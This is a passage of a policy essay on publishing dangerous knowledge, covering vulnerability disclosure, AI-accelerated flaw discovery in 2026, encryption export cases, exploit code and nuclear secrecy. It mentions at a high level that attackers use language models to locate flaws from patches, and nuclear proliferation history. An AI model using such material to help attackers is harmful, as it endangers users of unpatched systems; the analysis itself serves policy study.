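Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with two cases where flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. He wrote that there was no simple or fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. In the second case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give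 up. Software that detects fake voices might require someone to monitor calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe don't assess every factor for each case, so some of the entries here are inferences from their discussion.

| Factor | Software flaws | Master-key locks | AI voice fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful | Possibly, since the method starts from an ordinary key | States perhaps, small-time criminals less often |
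| Can they apply it? | Easily with a finished attack program, less easily from a description | Yes, with some patience | Easily with a finished tool, less easily from a paper |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually | Only replacing the system | Partial ones, such as detection or calling back |
| What does it cost to spread? | Little where updates are automatic | A lot, because someone must change each lock | A lot, because people must change their habits |
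| Whom does publication help more? | Usually defenders, once there is a patch | Attackers, until owners replace the locks | Attackers more often than with software |

The last row is a judgement, because the framework doesn't assign numbers to the factors or specify how to weigh them against each other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication in AI will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than it does for software flaws. They support this with examples rather than measurements. They also consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a publication that slightly reduces security could still be worthwhile for its benefits to science or the economy.

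### Fixes that attackers see first

The software column describes a flaw that the maker patches before the public hears about it, with users getting the patch quickly. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, checked how often the patch comes first. They collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 flaws in 682 open-source projects, mostly from the decade before 2017, and compared the date of each fix with an estimate of when the flaw became public.

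Developers had a fix ready by the time the flaws became public for 78.8% of them, and for 88.1% of the most severe ones. That is a fairly good result for coordinated disclosure. The other 21.2% became public before there was a fix, and about a quarter of those still had none 30 days later. Open projects weren't unusual in this. An earlier study by Stefan Frei, which Li and Paxson cite, found that about 30% of Windows flaws had no patch when they became public.

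Openness causes a different problem when developers do fix a flaw early, because anyone can read the fix before most users can easily install it. Nearly 70% of the fixes were in the project's public code before the announcement, and more than half of all the flaws had a fix there over a week before it. Open projects tend to save up fixes for the next regular release, and many users then wait for their version of Linux to include it. Meanwhile, someone who watches the repository can use the fix to locate the flaw and attack the people who are still waiting.

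In practice, an attacker watching these changes had to pick out the security fixes from many ordinary ones. Li and Paxson tried to train a program to do this from developers' notes and could not make it nearly accurate enough, partly because only about 6% of bug fixes concerned security. That difficulty gave users some protection, and AI is probably removing it. Greig (2026) reported in The Record that Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using language models to compare patches and product versions. The same tools work on patches for closed software, although the attacker has to wait for the release.

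A patch can also be wrong. About 7% of the flaws Li and Paxson studied needed more work because the first fix was incomplete, and nearly 5% of security fixes did some harm to the program. An incomplete fix is especially awkward because it draws attackers' attention to a flaw that is only partly fixed.

### The flood of 2026

In 2026 researchers began finding flaws much faster, largely because they were using AI to search code. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in mid-November that the year's CVE count had passed 100,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reported another count, 97,664 as of 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

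Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, according to the security firm VulnCheck, which says the share has stayed steady. In July, one of its researchers said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But a steady share of twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws to defend against. Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

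Attackers are also getting faster. According to VulnCheck, the median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Serious flaws can be exploited much sooner. An AI agent found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and Google saw a group of attackers using it within four days of its publication and five more groups within a week.

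Repairs have not kept up with reports of flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude Mythos Preview and other models to look for flaws, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of those it reports to open-source projects. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

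The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 5,087 reported flaws and 629 for which maintainers have released a fix. Cornelißen (2026) explained in *Glasswing* that the 217 are only those of the 629 that the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which may explain why it chose the harsher reading. In May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones, according to Openwall (2026). The share with a patch doubled in under six months, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

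The bottleneck is the people who check reported flaws. Of nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, outside security firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them. That rate includes flaws someone had already reported and real ones that maintainers don't intend to fix. It doesn't cover the thousands of reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published by early November, he had confirmed six as minor, had yet to judge nine, and had spent time on another 19 that he rejected as not being vulnerabilities.

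AI might relieve the shortage by writing the patches as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved, and sometimes wrote code that passed the tests but didn't fix the cause. Newer models may do better, and results from six difficult flaws are weak evidence about easy ones. For now, somebody who knows the program still has to check the patch.

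If anyone with a good model can find a flaw, keeping quiet about it protects users for less time, and the finder should tell the maker sooner. It would help to know how often two people find the same flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates in its ledger are not evidence of rediscovery by outsiders, although VulnCheck treats them as a sign that others are finding the flaws first.

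Publishing on a fixed date is harder to defend than it used to be. The deadline was meant to pressure companies that could fix a flaw but were stalling. It does little to speed up a volunteer who has forty reports to read. If researchers published thousands of serious flaws on day 90 whether or not they were patched, attackers could start exploiting them while most still had no patch. Withholding the details for 45 days after a patch also protects users less if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. Users benefit more from automatic updates than from a longer delay in publishing the details.

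For minor flaws, the shortage of maintainers is a reason to publish earlier. Since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity flaws only in public, where more people can help to assess and fix them. Such reports made up over 90% of those it had received in recent years. Attackers gain little from a minor flaw, so making these reports public adds little risk. The project still takes reports of serious flaws in private.

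## Information and working tools: the lesson of encryption and exploit code

Microsoft's March 2017 patch gave skilled attackers a clue to a flaw in Windows, while the leaked EternalBlue program let people exploit the same flaw without working out how. People arguing about openness often overlook this difference. They defend releasing a finished tool with reasons that apply to publishing knowledge, or object to publishing knowledge as if it were a finished tool.

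### From a general idea to a service

An idea becomes a tool in several steps, and each step leaves less for users to supply. The table shows these steps for an attack on a flawed program.

| What someone releases | Example | Skill the user still needs | Money and material the user still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea | Programs often trust messages they should check | Enough to find a flaw and build an attack | Time for research, computers, copies of likely targets |
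| Detailed description | Which part of one program fails, and on what input | Enough to devise an attack | Time, a computer, a copy of the program |
| Design | What the attack program must do, in order | Programming | Less time, the same equipment |
| Source code | The text of the attack program | Enough to translate it for the machine and adapt it | A computer |
| Packaged program | A file that is ready to run | Enough to start it and choose a target | A computer and a connection |
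| Service | Someone else runs the attack on request | Almost none | A fee |

Some steps take much longer than others. Getting from an idea to a detailed description may take years of research, but anyone with a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can usually turn finished source code into a running program in minutes. The last column matters more for physical technologies, since someone with a complete nuclear bomb design still has to obtain the nuclear material.

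A service requires the least from its users, but it can be easier to control than a published description because the operator keeps the tool and can turn customers away. This helps only if the operator is willing to do so, and some operators are criminals who rent out attacks.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a deadly germ. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a well-prepared reader can work out the rest. Even showing that something is possible may help rivals, who then know that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially effective possibility in material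 that is already public. Attackers have many options to search through, and a prominent warning can narrow the search.

Bostrom also uses "enemy hazard" for information that strengthens an opponent, and "development hazard" for progress that creates a dangerous capability regardless of who the current opponents are. American officials treated encryption as an enemy hazard. Critics of open-weight AI who worry that anyone could misuse it are describing a development hazard.

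These categories don't separate information from tools. A germ's genetic sequence and an attack program would both be data hazards, but the program works as soon as someone runs it, while someone must first turn the sequence into an organism. Idea hazards show that the top row of the table isn't always safe. A well-funded state laboratory may need only the idea, in which case a finished tool would add little to what it can do.

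Bostrom thinks the best response to dangerous information is often to do nothing, rather than keep it secret, because ignorance has dangers of its own. Another option, he says, is to spend less on discovering it. He warns that secrecy rules have often served special interests and that clumsy suppression attracts readers. Peter Wright's rather dull book *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

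### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign communications, and officials feared that good encryption would prevent this. The State Department therefore classed encryption software as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence. At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, but exporters still needed licences. Posting an encryption program on the internet counted as export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

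The Commerce Department's rules let anyone export source code printed on paper but required a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. Officials saw this loophole and reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan.

The best-known test of that weakness involved Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991 so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. Copies soon spread abroad, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann, which they dropped in 1996 without charging him. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code as a book. *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications* (Granick, 2005) describes how activists exported printouts that scanning software could read, so that people abroad could turn them back into files and compile them without understanding cryptography.

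### Code as speech and code as a tool

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had noticed that they covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that doesn't reveal the input. He thought this distinction was absurd, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to show that a programmer could easily build encryption out of a hash function.

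According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Bernstein described his encryption method in a mathematical paper, in less than four printed pages of source code, and in English instructions that followed the code almost word for word. The State Department first told him he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, it dropped its claim to the paper but not to the code or the English instructions. Yet the source code couldn't encrypt anything until a user added a hash function, which Bernstein had left out, and compiled the result.

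Two of the three judges sided with Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so the Constitution protects it as speech. The government argued that code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer without informing anyone. The majority answered that a computer can't use source code until someone compiles it, and that speech remains protected even when it has a practical function. They added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give officials the power to license talking. Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought that most people who wanted encryption code wanted to keep their messages private and had no interest in reading it.

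People often cite the Bernstein case for the broad claim that source code is protected speech, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes on its page *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*. The ruling was narrower. The majority wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive," and gave no opinion on compiled programs. They objected to a licensing system that had no clear criteria, no firm deadline and no court review. The court withdrew the ruling in 1999 to rehear the case, then sent the case back in April 2000 because the government had loosened the rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein lost in 2003, when a judge held that he no longer had standing to sue.

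Peter Junger, a law professor, got a more durable decision. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for an electronic version containing the same code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but that courts should consider its function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would directly reduce it. The judges didn't decide whether the encryption rules met that test, because the rules had just changed.

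The next year, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programs can be speech but upheld a ban on posting one because of what it could do. The program, DeCSS, unlocks the encryption on DVDs, and a hacker magazine had posted it. The court reasoned that a program can act after "a single click of a mouse", unlike a recipe, which has no effect until a cook reads it and decides to follow it. It also quoted the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, who compared DeCSS with book piracy. Someone who wanted to sell pirated books once needed a printing press, and the copyright owner could usually trace the copies back to it. Anyone who received DeCSS could copy both the films and the program and send them on. Kaplan concluded that the law had to act against distribution because the copies could not be stopped later.

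The Third Circuit went further in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The files ranged from plain text about assembly to ready-to-print files. New Jersey had made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing guns to anyone in the state who wasn't a licensed manufacturer. The court held that purely functional code isn't covered by the right to free speech if nobody uses it, or means to use it, to express anything. The publisher lost because it had not given the court enough facts to tell which of its files were expressive. In April the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review it, arguing that the appeals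 courts now disagree about when code counts as speech.

### Why openness won for encryption

Defenders of open encryption won when the US government relaxed its export rules in 2000. No final court judgment had forced the change, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. Several things made the controls difficult to defend. Businesses and their customers needed encryption to send card numbers and other private data over the internet. Copies of PGP were already abroad, and anyone could legally export a book of source code. The rules exempted most software that foreigners could already get elsewhere, but not encryption, so an American could need a licence to send people abroad a product already available to them there.

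The first limit on this precedent is that encryption mostly protects the person who uses it. As its use spread, more people had private messages and safer payments. Criminals benefit too. The WannaCry attackers used encryption to lock their victims' files, but they needed a separate tool to break in. Many other dangerous tools mainly harm people who never chose to use them.

Officials also feared an unusual harm, losing access to other people's messages. People could die if an agency missed a terrorist's plan as a result, but agencies had other ways to investigate, and somebody still had to carry out the attack. In Bernstein's case the government didn't argue that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the judges never had to decide what to do about a program that could cause a disaster soon after release.

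The copies already abroad were a good reason not to control PGP, but a poor reason to release something new. Kaplan also thought nobody could stop the copying of DeCSS, but he used this as a reason to restrict it. If a release can't be undone, withdrawing it later is pointless, so the decision to make the first release matters more. The history of encryption supports publishing an AI system that mainly protects its users or does what existing downloads already do. It doesn't show that a new system for attacking people would be safe to publish.

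### Exploit code

Exploit code is a closer comparison for such a system. It is a program that uses a flaw to do something a computer's owner didn't allow, such as reading private files. Granick argued that exploit code should circulate, though she accepted that it is a tool as well as speech, and that its function "allows otherwise ignorant people to become attackers." She also expected people to abuse computer security research more often than microbiology, where an attacker needs rare training and expensive equipment.

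One reason was that defenders need exploit code. They can run it against their own systems to check that a patch works, adjust firewalls, or set up a scanner to recognise the attack. A working exploit may also help a software company find the fault and push the company to act. Tools for attack and testing are often identical, as more than eighty security specialists told the Council of Europe when it was drafting a treaty on computer crime. In those cases, banning the attack tool would also ban the testing tool.

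Granick also argued that exploit code protects customers from the companies they buy from. Lexmark used a chip to make some of its printers reject other firms' toner cartridges. Static Control Components sold chips that imitated Lexmark's, and Lexmark sued but lost on appeal. Granick counted the imitation chips as exploit code and thought such cases were perhaps the best reason to allow it. Such cases are a good argument against a total ban, but a program that lets people use cheaper toner has little in common with code for breaking into a hospital's network.

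She also feared that any restriction would catch honest researchers. Bret McDanel spent sixteen months in prison for emailing his former employer's customers about a flaw in its messaging service. Prosecutors later conceded that the conviction was wrong. But McDanel had sent people a warning, so his case is better evidence for protecting researchers who share information than for giving them a right to publish working attacks.

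Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security, objected to arguments like Granick's. He said exploit code would put far more people at risk than would use it to protect themselves. Granick answered that skilled defenders can share their results with everyone else. One expert can write a firewall rule that thousands of companies use. This is a fair point, but attackers share their work just as easily, and defenders still have to get people to install the protection.

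Granick also doubted that withholding exploit code did much good once a patch was out, because attackers could work backwards from the patch. She cited Microsoft's figures for three self-spreading programs. Nimda appeared 331 days after the patch for the flaw it used, Blaster after 26 days and Sasser, in 2004, after 17. These figures show that skilled people were getting faster, but not that unskilled people could do the same. A program that spreads by itself needs only one capable author, so withholding the code from everyone else may achieve little. But if someone has to choose and attack each victim separately, a published exploit can greatly increase the number of attacks.

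Part of her case has weakened with time. She wrote that the harm from computer attacks was almost entirely economic, and that operators could use backups or keep vital systems off public networks. But twelve years later, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals.

Many researchers also applied coordinated disclosure to exploit code. Delaying publication works because an exploit for one flaw becomes less dangerous as people install the patch, while defenders can still learn from it. Delay would help much less with a tool that didn't depend on a particular flaw, since there would be no patch to wait for.

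### What puts a technology on one step or another

The form of a release is a poor guide to how close it is to a working tool. People with a scanner could turn the printed PGP book into a complete program, while the Snuffle source code couldn't encrypt a message. It is more useful to ask what a particular person would still have to do to get a working tool.

How close information comes to being a working tool depends partly on whether a machine can do the remaining work. Compilers turn source code into programs, and 3D printers turn designs into plastic parts. Language models can now write many programs from a description in plain English, so English instructions like Bernstein's may be nearly as useful as source code. This makes it harder to regulate tools without regulating speech, as the Ninth Circuit anticipated in its remark about spoken commands.

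The effect of publication also depends on what users need besides a computer. If they need a scarce material or years of laboratory practice, even a detailed publication may leave them far from a working result, and governments can control the material or the equipment. If an ordinary computer is enough, governments have no comparable material or equipment to control.

Model weights are hard to place, because a running model can produce descriptions, designs and programs of its own.

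## Nuclear weapons: public designs and scarce material

Critics who compare open-weight AI with nuclear weapons are thinking of a technology that governments have kept from nearly everyone. Governments tried to do this by keeping information secret and by controlling the material a bomb is made from, and the two methods had very different results.

A nuclear bomb works by a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that split more atoms. Only a few substances, called fissile materials, can sustain this reaction in a bomb. One is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, a process called enrichment. Another is plutonium, which is made in nuclear reactors. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing fissile material the most difficult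 step in building a weapon.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists disliked the idea of secrecy and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time.

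Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. The next question was whether a splitting atom released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep work on this secret. Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris and said a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks, and in March 1939 Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

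Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and had just agreed to hold their papers back. At the end of March, Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to the journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, and so did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

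Joliot refused. He believed in open science and couldn't imagine everyone keeping to such a pact. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and he had seen a news report that seemed to show the Americans had already announced the result, though it was about a different, harmless effect. In April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed.

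The plan needed everyone's consent, so one refusal ended it. Joliot's reasoning was the kind Shevlane and Dafoe warn against, in which each researcher publishes because somebody else is about to.

A second attempt, in 1940, was more successful. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded others to do the same. That June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step towards making plutonium. The Berkeley physicists hadn't noticed the connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the sensitive ones privately and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. Within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing important work on fission, though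 no official had ordered them to.

### Did secrecy mislead the Germans?

The best-known claim for this secrecy concerns carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish the figure. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in German graphite. The German programme gave up on carbon and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

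Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the story of a German blunder. They reworked Bothe's experiment with modern data and found that his graphite did absorb too many neutrons, because it contained boron. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but thought making purer carbon in quantity was practically impossible.

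The Americans had also struggled with boron, until they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. They then gave graphite the highest priority in war production. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement, and its steelworks needed the coke it had. Park and colleagues therefore attribute the German decision to materials and wartime priorities. From Fermi's figure, the Germans would have learned that pure graphite was worth looking for, which might have mattered in 1940. But they would still have lacked the coke to make it, so the withheld paper is a weak example of secrecy stopping a bomb.

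### The Smyth Report and information that is born secret

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It told the public roughly what had been done and showed the project's scientists what they were now free to discuss. Smyth covered the uranium bomb at some length but wrote little about the plutonium bomb, according to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The report left out the chemistry and machining of plutonium, which Dennis counts among the project's real secrets. Anyone starting a programme after 1945 already knew from the explosions that a bomb was possible.

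Congress drew a much stricter line in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and kept it when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The law created a category called "restricted data", which includes information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. Unlike most government secrets, which an official has to classify, restricted data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works alone from library books. It stays secret until the government releases it. Lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified".

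It was unclear how far the rule applied to publishers. In 1979, the lawyer James Goodale argued in the New York Law Journal that the Act punishes people who "communicate" restricted data, and that national security laws usually distinguish communicating from publishing.

### Three physicists and a library

By then the government had already secretly tested how much protection it gained by keeping weapon designs secret. In spring 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials were worried about which country would get the bomb next.

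The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes the rules. The weapon had to be powerful enough to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations." The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but no classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions could not reveal whether the physicists were on the right track. They also needed security clearances, because under the Atomic Energy Act anything they worked out would immediately be secret.

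They finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory ran a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967. A workshop could have built the device from their report. James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and Dobson recalled that it would have been comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built the device, so these estimates rest on expert judgement. Two Livermore reviewers wrote a critique that is still mostly blacked out, and the Nuclear Museum reports that some experts doubt the designers' confidence was justified.

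Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The wartime designers had more experience, but these three knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published work on explosives and reactors.

The project's estimates showed that plutonium would be the main expense. A reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build, and running them would take about $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. The design had taken only about three person-years of work. Secrecy about the design could therefore delay a determined country by a few years at most, but the country would still have to build an industry to produce plutonium.

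### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had used only unclassified sources. The government asked a federal court to block the article under the Atomic Energy Act. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March, one of very few in American history to stop a publication in advance.

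Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine from publishing would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it to publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers published it. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper published that too. The government dropped the case, and the appeals court lifted the injunction without deciding whether the law on restricted data was constitutional. The magazine printed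 the article in November.

The government had undermined its own position. According to the magazine's account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, officials admitted that they had "mistakenly" declassified scores of documents at least as secret as the article and put them on public library shelves. By suing, the government also showed everyone which of the many amateur theories about the hydrogen bomb was worth reading, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

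Warren was right that a judge should worry more about an irreversible mistake. But his comparison assumed that the injunction could keep the secret and that the article would make a large difference. Neither was likely, because the article's sources were public and a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off. Readers without fissile material could not build either.

### From a design to a working bomb

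A design also leaves out much of what builders need to know. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and can't get from written instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that it is crucial to nuclear weapons. They thought that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, the weapons would in a sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them later would have to redo much of the work.

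The wartime physicists expected to have trouble producing the fissile material, but thought that turning it into a bomb would be simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

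Dennis also cites later programmes. The Soviet Union had detailed documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to test a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design from China in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but this seems to have done little to speed up its programme. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed, and one of them did not knock over the tower that held the device.

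None of these cases isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in those four years, and Livermore's designers were trying something new. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. He also points out that the need for tacit knowledge can shrink. Early users of PCR, a method of copying DNA, depended on the one technician in the laboratory who could get it to work, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

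The Nth Country Experiment is consistent with this, since Dobson and Selden only had to produce a design. They never had to machine plutonium or find out why a test had failed.

### How inspectors use the material

Anyone who wants to build a bomb needs fissile material, however much they know about bomb design. The material is therefore a chokepoint, a scarce input through which a technology can still be controlled. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Plant operators record how much material they hold, receive and ship. Inspectors weigh and sample it to check these records, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. If a plant can't account for some of its material, someone may be diverting it to a weapon.

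Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and test the cloths for microscopic traces of nuclear material. In 2003 they found traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment that had supposedly never been used to produce it. Iran replied that the machines had arrived contaminated from Pakistan, which revealed where it had bought them.

These methods depend on the material being physical. If someone steals a kilogram, the owner has a kilogram less. Each bomb needs its own supply, so a state that wants ten bombs has to run its plants for much longer than a state that wants one, which gives inspectors more time to notice. The methods work less well on undeclared plants, which became a bigger problem as plants got smaller.

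### The gas centrifuge

The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A plant that size is difficult to build and even more difficult to hide. By the 1960s, engineers could enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimated that a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes him as saying that it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

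In the 1960s, the United States pressed the Netherlands and other countries to classify centrifuge technology, but it leaked anyway. According to Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work in 1972 for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium for power stations. Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant without official clearance. In late 1974 his employers had him translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges and left him alone with them for 16 days. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s.

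Khan's network then sold centrifuge parts to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea. Libya alone reportedly paid more than $100 million. It received 20 complete centrifuges, parts for 200 more and a set of bomb blueprints, and it ordered parts for 10,000 of a better model. In October 2003 authorities intercepted a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

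The Khan case is the best nuclear example of leaked know-how spreading a dangerous capability, but blueprints were only part of what leaked. Khan had a doctorate in metallurgy, three years inside the industry and a list of companies that would sell him parts, so he took much of the tacit knowledge with him. Libya had drawings and finished machines but still failed to enrich uranium for a bomb.

Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that even the leak mattered less than people think, because nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export rules can control. He counted 14 countries that had developed centrifuges with minimal technical resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running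 a research programme is still hard, and Libya and possibly Iraq failed at it.

If Kemp is right, scarce material can't explain why so few states have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are still fewer than ten. Kemp thinks most states stop once they could build a weapon if they had to, because they value their ties with the United States and other countries more than an arsenal. He wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states want bombs. Still, restricting supply and reducing demand support each other. Inspections and export rules slow a programme down and make it more likely to be noticed, which gives other governments time to bargain or threaten.

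### Chips as enrichment plants, weights as material

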